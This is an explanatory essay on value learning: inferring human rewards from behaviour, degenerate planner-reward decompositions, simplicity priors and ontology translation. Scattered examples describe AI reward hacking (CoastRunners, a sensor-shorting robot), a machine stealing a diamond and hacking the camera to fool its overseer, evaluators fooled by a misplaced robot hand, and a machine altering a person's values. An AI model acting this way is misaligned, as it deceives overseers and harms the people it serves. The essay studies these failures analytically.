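# Type-level constraints on learned models of human values

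## What is being learned when a machine learns a person's values?

Value learning is an area of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that can infer what people want from what they do. Its best-known technical form is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem of extracting a reward function from behaviour that they took to be optimal. This behaviour usually consists of demonstrations by an expert, which the reward function has to explain, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) put it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

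It isn't enough for a model of a person's values to explain their behaviour, because a machine can explain everything a person does by concluding that the person wants to do exactly that. This is a degenerate solution, meaning one that fits all the behaviour without giving any useful information about what the person wants to someone trying to help. One way to rule out such solutions might be to restrict the form of the model, for example by specifying what a value function can take as input or what a model of human decision-making can look like. These restrictions are called type-level constraints, after the types that programming languages use to classify data. Before the machine sees any data, they limit which models it can consider.

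### Why infer values instead of copying behaviour

Programmers often write the reward function by hand, sometimes with odd results. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning program got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

The other alternative is to copy people, which is enough for many jobs. Armstrong and Mindermann say it falls short when the machine must outperform people, work in a new environment, or be open to inspection. For example, a machine that has only memorised a driver's turns on her way to work can't help her when the council closes a bridge, but one that has learned her destination can find another route. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct,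 robust, and transferable definition of the task". Imitation can also at best match human performance, as Rohin Shah points out in *What is ambitious value learning?*, whereas ambitious value learning aims at a machine that does better for people than they could do for themselves.

A machine can predict very well what people do and still be wrong about what they want. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a pantry that orders food by predicting what its owner will eat. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and manages it by buying only small bags. The pantry's predictions are excellent, so it orders more and bigger bags, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. More data would improve the predictions but wouldn't fix this problem.

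What happened in the fictional pantry also happens in real systems. Developers train X-ray software on radiologists' diagnoses, and radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical software that allows for this fatigue. They also describe an audit of Facebook's news feed, which ranked posts by friends of another race lower (in India, friends of another religion), even after the auditors allowed for how much users cared about the content. When asked directly, the same users valued both groups' posts about equally. Kleinberg and colleagues blame automatic, unreflective clicking. In support, they note that Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and that time pressure in a laboratory version seemed to increase the bias. This is decent evidence of a gap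 between what people click on and what they prefer, but it depends on treating the survey answer as the real preference and the click as the slip. A sceptic could reply that people give researchers the respectable answer, and the click data alone can't confirm or rule that out.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an idealized version of value learning in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post that Shah republished in 2018 in a series on the subject. A machine has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy problem because it leaves out the practical obstacles of limited data and computing, but he thinks it is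 still wide open.

The assumption about data is very generous. Shah allows the experimenter to put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their whole life, and watch what they do. A reader objected that someone with different memories may be a different person with different values. Shah replied that, if so, this is a problem for every scheme for finding a person's true utility function, not just value learning.

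The problem is hard even when nothing about the person's behaviour remains unknown. Accuracy is normally the only standard for a model in machine learning, and here the table is already perfectly accurate. A machine that acts on the table will do what the person would have done, including their mistakes. To do better, it needs a model of those mistakes that determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. This makes the model of mistakes, in Christiano's phrase, "the main affair". Accuracy cannot be used to choose this model, because every combination of wants and mistakes that reproduces the table is equally accurate.

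The error models in use are simple. Some add random noise to the observations, and others assume that people choose randomly but favour better actions. Christiano grants that this works in narrow settings such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company, because people are not rational agents with some noise added. Their decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he suspects it is something like reproductive success, which is not what value learning is meant to find.

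Another suggestion from Shah's readers was to first learn how people want their lives to go, and then infer their other values from that. Shah replied that this is also a model of human mistakes, one that assumes people may be wrong in anything they do except in what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought it was better than most such models but might still be false.

People routinely infer each other's goals, even from actions that fail, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Anyone who sees a stranger pushing at a door marked "pull" knows that the stranger wants to open it. The onlooker relies on prior beliefs, including beliefs about what people generally want from doors and how they generally get them wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions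 about a person's values or biases that observation alone cannot supply. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

### Revealed preference

Economists have argued about the same inference for much longer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. The method that took hold, revealed preference, infers what people want from their choices by assuming that they choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show that even full rationality and unlimited data are not enough to determine a person's welfare without further assumptions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective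 Equilibrium*, write the difficulty as an equation in which the actual choice equals the best choice plus an error. Revealed preference sets the error near zero. Policies that nudge people towards one option assume that everybody errs in the same direction, and recommender systems assume that the errors average out.

A well-chosen assumption can help separate a person's preferences from her mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a woman who, after six heads in a row, accepts worse odds to bet on tails. If her liking for money doesn't depend on the coin, she must wrongly believe that tails is more likely. If she then asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she evidently prefers blueberries, because she chose them for the outcome she thinks more likely. Without the assumption about money, we couldn't infer from this choice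 which berry she prefers. A harder question is whether a consistent set of preferences always lies beneath the mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* critically examines behavioural economists' practice of reconstructing such a set, and Christiano regards the equivalent assumption in value learning as optimistic.

### States, rewards, planners and their types

A state describes how things stand at one moment, and an action is something the person can do in that state. S is the set of states, and A is the set of actions. A transition function gives the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Armstrong and Mindermann build their analysis on these parts and add a fixed starting state.

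A policy, π, specifies what the person does in every state. A reward function, R, scores each state and action by how much the person wants them. Most models also discount later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the total value r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

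Armstrong and Mindermann use the term planner, p, for whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour. It includes all of the person's competence and biases, so a forgetful person and a careful one may have the same reward function but different planners. A planner and a reward function R form a decomposition of the observed policy π if together they reproduce it, so that p(R) = π.

Programmers describe the form of such objects with a compact notation called a type signature. For example, a function that calculates someone's age from their date of birth has the signature age: Date → Number, meaning that it takes a date and returns a number. In a language with strict types, giving this function a photograph produces an error before the program runs. The check covers only the kinds of input and output, so a function that returns 7 for every date of birth also has the correct type.

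Functions can also take other functions as input or return them as output. Route-finding software takes a preference, such as "fastest" or "no tolls", and returns a rule that gives the turn to take at each junction. Its type is Preference → (Junction → Turn), and a planner's type has the same form.

| Object | Type signature | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | R: S × A → ℝ | A state and an action go in, a number comes out |
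| Policy | π: S → A | A state goes in, an action comes out |
| Planner | p: (S × A → ℝ) → (S → A) | A reward function goes in, a policy comes out |

The last line is often shortened to p: rewards → policies. Armstrong and Mindermann keep rewards between −1 and 1, which is only a difference of scale. The notation assumes that the machine and the person divide the world into the same states. If they do not, the machine also needs a translation from its states to the person's.

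An observer sees π and has to recover both p and R. Different pairs can produce the same π, much as different pairs of numbers multiply to 12.

### A person and two rooms

A small case shows how much this leaves open. A person is in room A or room B. Each hour they can stay or move to the other room, and an observer sees them move every time. (The rooms are states. The A in S × A is still the set of actions, here "stay" and "move".) Christiano's lookup table has only two rows in this example, "in room A, move" and "in room B, move", and another year of observation would add nothing to it.

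Here are four readings of that table.

1. The person wants to move, and does.
2. The person wants nothing in particular. They move from habit, and would move whatever they wanted.
3. The person wants to stay put but is perverse, and always does the opposite of what would satisfy them.
4. The person wants to be in room B but is restless. Going from A to B serves them well, and leaving B is a mistake.

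Every reading predicts the person's next move perfectly, but the readings imply different things about how well the person is doing and what a helpful machine should do about it. In a numerical example, the person starts in room B, γ = 0.9, and they receive a reward of 1 for each hour in which they get what they want. Someone who gets it every hour forever has a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

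| Reading | What earns the reward | Value of always moving | Best possible value | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to move | Moving | 10 | 10 | Hold the door open |
| Habit | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Perverse | Staying | 0 | 10 | Lock the door |
| Restless | Being in room B | about 5.3 | 10 | Lock the door when the person is in B |

The restless person is in room B only every other hour, so they collect 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. A machine that acted for them by imitating them faithfully would collect the same amount.

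The first reading could be true, since some people do pace for exercise. But it is degenerate, as are the habit and perversity readings, because readings of these kinds can be constructed to fit any behaviour. Had the person stayed in room B all year, a machine could have concluded just as easily that they wanted to stay, stayed from habit, or wanted to leave and perversely did not. The restless reading at least includes a claim about the rooms that a helper could use, but the record supports it no better than the opposite reading, in which a restless person wants to be in room A.

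Watching for longer cannot separate these readings, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a general preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. A designer could instead restrict the form of the model. Forbidding rewards that depend on actions would leave the machine unable to represent "wants to move", and forbidding planners that ignore the reward function would rule out habit as an explanation. Can restrictions like these exclude the useless readings and still allow the true one?

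## Why do behaviour and simplicity leave degenerate solutions in place?

Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume that the machine already has the person's whole policy π and only needs to split it into a planner and a reward function. They published the final version of this work in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

Researchers already knew that behaviour can fail to pin down a reward function in some fairly harmless ways. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a helper doesn't need to tell these reward functions apart. A person may also have faced too few situations to reveal much, as when a driver crosses the river by the only bridge. Watching people act optimally in enough different environments solves that problem. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another ambiguity, which comes from irrationality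 and which more environments do not necessarily remove.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. It also excludes very few planners, only those that do not return π for any reward function.

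The two-room example is small enough to count every possibility. This count illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but they do not give it themselves. Suppose a reward function assigns either 0 or 1 to each of four actions: staying in A, moving out of A, staying in B and moving out of B. That makes 2⁴ = 16 reward functions. There are four policies, since the person can either stay or move in each room. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion.

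Each of the 16 reward functions has the same number of planners that turn it into the observed policy of always moving. Requiring that policy fixes the planner's output for one reward function and leaves its outputs for the other 15 free, so the number is 4¹⁵, or about 1.1 billion.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that all planners are equally likely, whatever the person wants. Under every reward function, the chance of seeing a person who always moves is 4¹⁵/4¹⁶, or one in four. The observation rules out three-quarters of all planner-reward pairs, but because it is equally likely under every reward function, it gives the observer no reason to favour any of them. If each reward function had a probability of 1/16 before, it still does afterwards.

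Armstrong and Mindermann write the general point as a formula:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The left side is the probability of the behaviour if the person wants R. To calculate it, the observer needs P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour, which can't be learned from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, Qian (2026) adopts their idea without testing it and builds it into a general theory of agents, in which the world supplies a target for beliefs but none for goals.

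### The cost of not knowing

Perhaps a machine could manage without knowing the reward function, by finding a course of action that does tolerably well under all of them. The usual measure for this is regret, the gap between the best value available under R and the value that a policy actually collects:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. That work is about machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets full marks for standing in the shower because the water has short-circuited its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as another corrupted signal, an imperfect version of what the person would do if they were fully rational. The bound is:

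max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each reward function R, whose values lie between 0 and 1, with 1 − R. They choose the corruption so that the robot observes the same thing in both cases. Over t steps, a policy's total rewards under R and 1 − R add up to t, so the robot loses in one case whatever it gains in the other.

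Suppose a helper decides where the person spends the next ten hours, knowing only that they want to be in one of the two rooms. If it chooses seven hours in B and three in A, the person loses three hours if they wanted B and seven if they wanted A. The two possible losses always add up to ten, so the larger is at least five, and the helper can do no better than to split the time equally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains almost the same example, in which no policy does better than alternating between two states, and alternating loses half of the attainable value. A cautious helper would therefore have the person pace between the rooms, as they already did without its help.

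When rewards can depend on actions, the result is worse than the bound suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann consider policies that always take the same action in the same state. For any such policy, one reward function gives −1 for each action the policy takes and 1 for any other action, and under that function the regret is the maximum possible.

Neither research team finds these results surprising, because they come from assuming nothing. Mathematicians call them No Free Lunch theorems, after similar results about search methods. The standard remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses, which usually works because most of the troublesome possibilities are very complicated. For instance, nearly all of the 4.3 billion planners in the two-room example are arbitrary lists that match reward functions with policies.

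### Three degenerate pairs

To show that simplicity fails here, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs from the policy. Their greedy planner, p_g, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A minus sign in front of a planner means the planner treats every reward as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R).

| Pair | What the planner does | What the reward function pays | In the two rooms |
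|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: (p_π, 0) | Returns π, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Moves from habit and wants nothing |
| Greedy: (p_g, R_π) | Takes the best-paid action | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Wants to move, and does |
| Anti-greedy: (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the worst-paid action | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Wants to stay, and perversely moves |

All three pairs reproduce π. The indifferent planner returns π by construction. In the greedy pair, the action with the highest reward in each state is the one π takes, because R_π rewards nothing else. In the anti-greedy pair, the two minus signs cancel, so it chooses the same actions as the greedy pair.

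The same cancellation works for any decomposition. If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = π too, so even the true account of a person has a counterpart that fits the same behaviour with exactly the opposite values. In the true account, the restless person wants to be in room B and keeps leaving by mistake. In the counterpart, they hate room B, are right to leave it, and keep going back by mistake. A helper who believed the counterpart would keep them out of room B permanently.

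### Why these pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A short loop can print a million nines, so they have much lower complexity than a million random digits. A learner with a simplicity prior starts by giving shorter programs higher probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

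Start with any planner and reward function that reproduce the person's behaviour, and suppose we already have a program for them. A few additions turn it into a program for a degenerate pair:

1. Run the planner on the reward function. The output is π, and the cost is one instruction.
2. For the indifferent pair, wrap π in a function that discards its input and returns π, then add a reward function that always returns 0.
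3. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that runs π on the given state and returns 1 if the result matches the given action and 0 if it doesn't. Then add the greedy planner, which needs a loop over the actions and a note of the best one so far.
4. For the anti-greedy pair, add two minus signs to the greedy pair.

A program for everything a person would ever do might run to billions of bits, but these additions stay the same length however long it is. Let c be the length in bits of the longest one. Every degenerate pair is then at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if these conversions, and the one from a pair to its negated twin, each add at most c bits. They prove that in such a language all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum, and that a pair and its twin differ in length by at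 most c bits.

Penalising running time as well as length hardly affects the indifferent pair, which runs π only once. The greedy pair looks wasteful, because it runs π once for every available action to find out which one π recommends. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it avoids the penalty if planners can read the reward function's code. The planner can check whether the code is just π in a wrapper and, if so, run π directly.

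Limiting the complexity of one part alone doesn't help either, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. In the two-room example, a mixture might describe a person as leaving room A from habit and room B because they want to move, which fits the behaviour perfectly but is just as useless as the degenerate pairs.

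### What remains a conjecture

This proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pair, but not that they are simpler than the true one. Occam's razor picks the wrong answer only if the true pair is noticeably longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but label this a conjecture, partly because they have no formal definition of a reasonable decomposition. They point out that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

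The main argument is that human error is extremely detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person has to include how strong the effect is, which goods it applies to, and how much the person loses because of it. Degenerate accounts contain almost none of this detail. In the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person never makes a mistake, and in the anti-greedy pair, they lose exactly one unit at every step.

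They also argue that the true account contains information that isn't in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and got different answers about what was rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can affect what people say about their own values. If the judgement depends on who makes it and when, a description of it has to specify both.

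Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as indicative rather than as proof.

### Could the true pair be the simplest after all?

The proofs don't rule out the possibility that simplicity favours the true pair. The degenerate pairs all contain π, and the shortest way to write π might be to write down the true planner and the true reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. The indifferent pair would then be longer than the true pair, because it would contain the true pair plus some extra code. If each extra bit halves the probability, 20 bits of extra code would make the indifferent pair about a million times less likely than the true one.

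The arguments for the conjecture don't rule out this possibility. Detailed biases make the true pair long, but they also make π long, and what matters is the difference between the two lengths. The failed search for a theory of rationality is also weak evidence, because a description can be short without being usable. For example, "Find the shortest program that behaves like this person, and read off its parts" is a short instruction that nobody could carry out.

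The argument from extra information is harder to dismiss. However good the compression, a file that unpacks into a picture and a second, detailed, unrelated one has to be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone. The first picture stands for the person's policy, and the second for the record of their mistakes, which only the true pair contains. The argument holds if the policy and the mistakes really are unrelated. But if a short program could work out the mistakes from the policy, including the second picture would barely enlarge the file, and whether such a program exists is what is in dispute.

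Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and this kind of explanation also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that everything happens as it did. Or the entire history could be the initial condition, with laws that do nothing. These versions are hardly longer than the shortest correct account, for the same reason as before. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics, which raises the question of why it should be useless for values.

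One difference between laws of nature and planners is how many examples we have of each at work. A law of nature turns each state of the world into the next, so history contains an enormous number of examples of the law acting on different inputs. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up the machine has only one example. It can't give the same person different wants to find out what policy their planner would then produce.

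The other difference is in how the result is used. Physicists mostly need correct predictions, and a degenerate account provides them. It fails only on questions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the only law is that everything happens as it did, then posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. A machine meant to help someone has to take the reward function out of the pair and pursue it, which makes the negated twin (−p, −R) dangerous. Physical theories have such twins too, but their minus signs cancel in every prediction. In value learning, they cancel only while the planner and the reward function stay together. A machine that keeps −R but replaces −p with its own competent planning will pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

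A strict simplicity prior might favour the version without the minus signs, if we could tell which version that is. Suppose one chess program looks for the move with the highest score, and another negates all the scores and looks for the lowest. If the second program's engineers had also swapped the codes for plus and minus, the two programs could run on identical circuits in identical ways, and it would be odd to say that one of them had the goal of losing.

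The shortest program for a person may also not contain a planner and a reward function at all. If behaviour comes from a tangle of mechanisms, the shortest program might simulate those mechanisms, and dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes would add an extra layer. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it, and the preference stance, which attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them. The best description for predicting people need not be the best one for helping them. These points make the conjecture more likely than not, though there is no proof.

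Even if Occam's razor did favour the true pair, a small probability of a wrong reward function could still do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can use manipulation or brain surgery to turn a person into a perfect maximiser of some other reward function. Suppose the machine assigns a 5% probability to the altered person really wanting what they now pursue. The original goal is hard to achieve and worth at most 4. The new one is easy and worth 10, and pursuing it still yields 3.9 by the original standard. The expected value is 4 if the machine leaves the person alone and 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 3.9, or about 4.2, if it alters them, so it alters them.

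### Which programming language?

The proofs hold only for a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has a settled definition of one. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a huge program. Translating between any two given languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large.

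In most sciences the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because a false theory that the language favours eventually makes a false prediction. But all the pairs that fit the policy will always make the same predictions about the person, so more data can't remove any advantage that the language gives to some of them.

A designer might be able to use this by choosing a language in which ordinary human wants have short descriptions, but they would have to know what those wants are. The language would then contain the designer's opinion on the question the machine was supposed to answer, and calling the result Occam's razor would make that opinion harder to notice.

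*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises a more general doubt about simplicity. It considers decisions where the data can't settle which theory is true, and finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It also quotes Sterkenburg's opposing argument from 2025 that statistical learning theory justifies Occam's razor without assuming that the truth is simple. Even if Sterkenburg is right about learning from data, the pairs in this problem already fit all the data there could be. The paper also asks whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions, which is the more urgent question for a machine that has to choose between R and −R.

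### What if human values are simple and people serve them fairly well?

This objection adds an assumption to simplicity. People are not perfectly rational, but their behaviour surely serves their values better than random behaviour would. Perhaps that is enough to rule out habit and perversity as general explanations of what people do.

A bonus for reward functions that people serve well does count against perversity, but it favours the greedy pair. If the person in our example wants to be in room B, always moving scores about 5.3 out of a possible 10, and two of the four policies do better. If they want to move, it scores 10 out of 10 and no policy does better. R_π is by definition the reward function that people serve perfectly, so no other reward function gets a larger bonus.

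The objection can be written as a formula that scores each reward function by its simplicity (2 to the power of minus its length in bits) divided by the share of random policies that would serve it at least as well as the person does. Suppose a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and a 300-bit program describes them all. Their true reward function takes 100 bits, and they serve it better than all but one in a million random policies, so its score is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰. R_π takes slightly more than 300 bits, but only one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ serves it equally well, so its score is about 2⁷⁰⁰. Weighting the random policies differently would change these figures, but the choice of weights is another assumption.

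A machine that accepted R_π would hold the door open all day for someone who longed to sit down in room B. R_π is therefore too far from that person's values to support even the more modest version of the objection, which is that the machine would learn roughly correct values and programmers could then refine its model of human limits.

The objection succeeds if "fairly well" stands for an account of human error detailed enough to distinguish an anchoring effect from a taste for good chocolate. Simplicity may then help us choose between the remaining explanations. For example, a man says he cares about the poor, gives little, and gives it where people will notice. Perhaps he cares and has several separate excuses, or perhaps he wants people to think he cares. Many of us would choose the second explanation because it is simpler. But we relied on what we already believe about people to narrow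 the possibilities to two sensible explanations.

### Normative assumptions

Such beliefs are normative assumptions, and people need them as much as machines do because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to both. Someone who sees a man bet his rent on a horse and thinks "he'll regret that" relies on assumptions about rent, horses and regret.

Asking him would add no information, because speech is behaviour and the policy already includes everything he would say in reply to any question. The indifferent pair reproduces his sincere statement that he has goals in life, but as a product of habit. In reply to a similar suggestion, Shah pointed out that trusting what people say is itself an assumption about their mistakes.

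Programmers often make normative assumptions without noticing. Staff training software to recognise photographs of dogs can label examples by a fairly objective standard. But clickbait is roughly whatever people click on but don't really want to see, so labelling it requires a judgement about preferences. When staff choose the first examples, label the doubtful ones and correct results that look wrong, they use their own views about what people really want. This generally works, since people's views on such things are similar, but a correction that looks like routine debugging may put a programmer's values into the system.

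Stronger assumptions allow a machine to learn more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, then in general the observer can find out only which action the learner prefers in each state. In the two rooms, this would mean finding out only that the learner prefers to move in each room. If the observer assumes instead that the learner chooses better actions more often, according to an exact formula known as Boltzmann rationality, then the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each state. But this assumption is hard to believe of real people, since the paper notes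 that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need perfect estimates of how good each action is.

Armstrong and Mindermann worry about strong assumptions too, because a machine with a false model of human values can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. They hope a few minimal assumptions will be enough and data can supply the rest. Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name would take only a couple of bits of information, but close variants would remain. One variant describes a person who wants to do whatever they do, except on one Tuesday in March, when they made a mistake. We could exclude this too, and then the version with a Wednesday, but we would need a reason that covers all the variants at once.

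## What can a type signature rule out?

A type signature excludes whole classes of functions, including functions nobody has thought of yet. Perhaps one could exclude the useless accounts of a person's values, along with all their variants. Types do catch one mistake in value learning, which arises when a person and a machine represent the world differently.

### A type error between two ontologies

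An ontology here is the set of things and states that a person or machine uses to represent the world. The person in the two-room example thinks in terms of rooms. Suppose a helpful robot instead records the person's position as a distance in metres from the left-hand wall, and the doorway is at 4 metres.

A machine that learns values from what people do or say ends up with a function of the person's own states. Call it U_human, a reward function that scores states alone. But the robot has to choose between states as the robot represents them, so it needs a function of a different type:

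U_human: {states in the human ontology} → ℝ

U_AI: {states in the machine's ontology} → ℝ

U_human has a score for "room B" but none for "5.2 metres". Handing it to the robot is a type error, like giving a photograph to a function that expects a date. AI alignment researchers have used this argument against plans to learn human values first and then build a machine that optimises them. Such plans lack a step, an ontology translation τ that turns each state as the machine represents it into a state as the person represents it:

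τ: {states in the machine's ontology} → {states in the human ontology}

U_AI = U_human ∘ τ

The small circle means "apply τ, then apply U_human to the result". Here τ turns any distance below 4 metres into "room A" and any other distance into "room B". If U_human gives room B a score of 1 and room A a score of 0, then U_AI(5.2) = U_human(room B) = 1.

Even if psychologists one day describe every human bias and work backwards from behaviour to true preferences, those preferences will still be about human states, and the robot will still need τ.

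Types don't determine which τ to use, though, since a function that maps every distance to "room B" also has the right type. Designers also often adopt a translation without noticing. If people rate videos of a robot and a model learns to predict the ratings from the pixels, no translation appears in the program. The learned model still implies one, which maps each video to whatever people think is happening in it (the "human simulator" from the Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem). *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes gave good marks to a hand that was only in front of the ball.

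Some people doubt that this deserves so much attention. Machine learning often works in practice on problems that are provably unsolvable in general, because real data are more orderly than the theorems assume, and a machine might learn the right translation in the same way. Supporters of the argument accept that this could happen, but reply that we have seen orderly data make many ordinary learning tasks feasible and don't have the same evidence for translation.

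### Absorbing the translation into the planner

A different reply removes the type error altogether. The person's policy comes from their planner and their reward function, so π = p(U_human). Suppose we also have a map σ that goes the other way, from human states to machine states. We can then define a new planner p′ that accepts functions of machine states:

p′(U) = p(U ∘ σ)

If we give it U_AI, we get

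p′(U_AI) = p(U_AI ∘ σ) = p(U_human ∘ τ ∘ σ) = p(U_human) = π

The pair (p′, U_AI) reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, and its reward function has the type the robot needs. In this sense, a good enough model of human irrationality already includes the translation.

The reply originally used τ⁻¹, the inverse of τ, in place of σ. Our τ has no full inverse because it turns every distance from 4 metres upwards into the same human state, room B. The algebra only needs a one-sided inverse, meaning a σ with τ(σ(h)) = h for every human state h. Such a σ picks one machine state to stand for each human state, for example 2 metres for room A and 6 metres for room B. This is possible whenever each human state is the translation of at least one machine state. No such σ exists for a person who cares whether room A is haunted, because no distance in metres translates into "haunted".

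Even when σ exists, the policy does not determine the whole reward function. The planner p′ uses only the reward function's values at 2 metres and 6 metres, so any U with U(2) = 0 and U(6) = 1 produces the same policy, including one with U(5.2) = −100. A robot that learned this function would try to keep the person away from a spot in the middle of their favourite room, and nothing in the person's behaviour would correct it. We could require U to give the same score to every distance within a room, but we could not identify those distances without τ.

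### The diamond and the camera

In a well-known example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. The machine steals the diamond and hacks the camera so that the screen still shows it. The person is pleased and gives the machine a high rating. This rating has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation of the high rating | What the person wants |
|---|---|
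| The person doesn't understand what the machine knows, and takes "stolen, camera hacked" for "safe" | The diamond in the vault |
| The person's reward function is about the real vault, but their planner is biased towards high ratings whenever the screen shows a diamond | The diamond in the vault |
| The person wants to see a diamond on the screen | The picture |

All of the explanations predict the same rating, and none contains a type error. The explanations from misunderstanding and from bias describe the same person in different words, and absorbing the translation converts one into the other. The explanation from the picture is degenerate, and a machine that accepted it would conclude that the theft had gone well.

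Misunderstanding and bias lead to the same values, but the choice between them can affect what researchers do next. Someone who sees a bias will study how people rate videos and then correct the ratings, while someone who sees a failed translation will look for a way to tell the person that the diamond has gone, and then ask for a new rating. If that works, much of the study of biases becomes unnecessary. Those who favour absorbing the translation doubt that the difference matters much in practice, because anyone who describes human biases in the machine's terms has to translate anyway.

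A machine might also try to allow for the person's beliefs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied how much it could learn if it knew those beliefs exactly. They assume that people compare what they see by the value they expect to lie behind it, so their feedback reveals only averages. Suppose that someone who sees the diamond on the screen thinks it is 90% likely to be safe and 10% likely to be gone behind a hacked camera, and that they rate the picture at 0.9. This gives

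0.9 × (value of safe diamond) + 0.1 × (value of theft with hacked camera) = 0.9

The values 1 and 0 solve the equation, but so do 0 and 9, which describe a person who places no value on a safe diamond and a high value on a well-hidden theft. Lang and colleagues write B for the table of the person's beliefs and G for the true value of each course of events. They prove that, in general, comparisons leave open every alternative of the form G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ is any difference that is produced by some reward function and satisfies B·G′ = 0. This condition means that G′ averages to zero over the person's beliefs, whatever the person sees.

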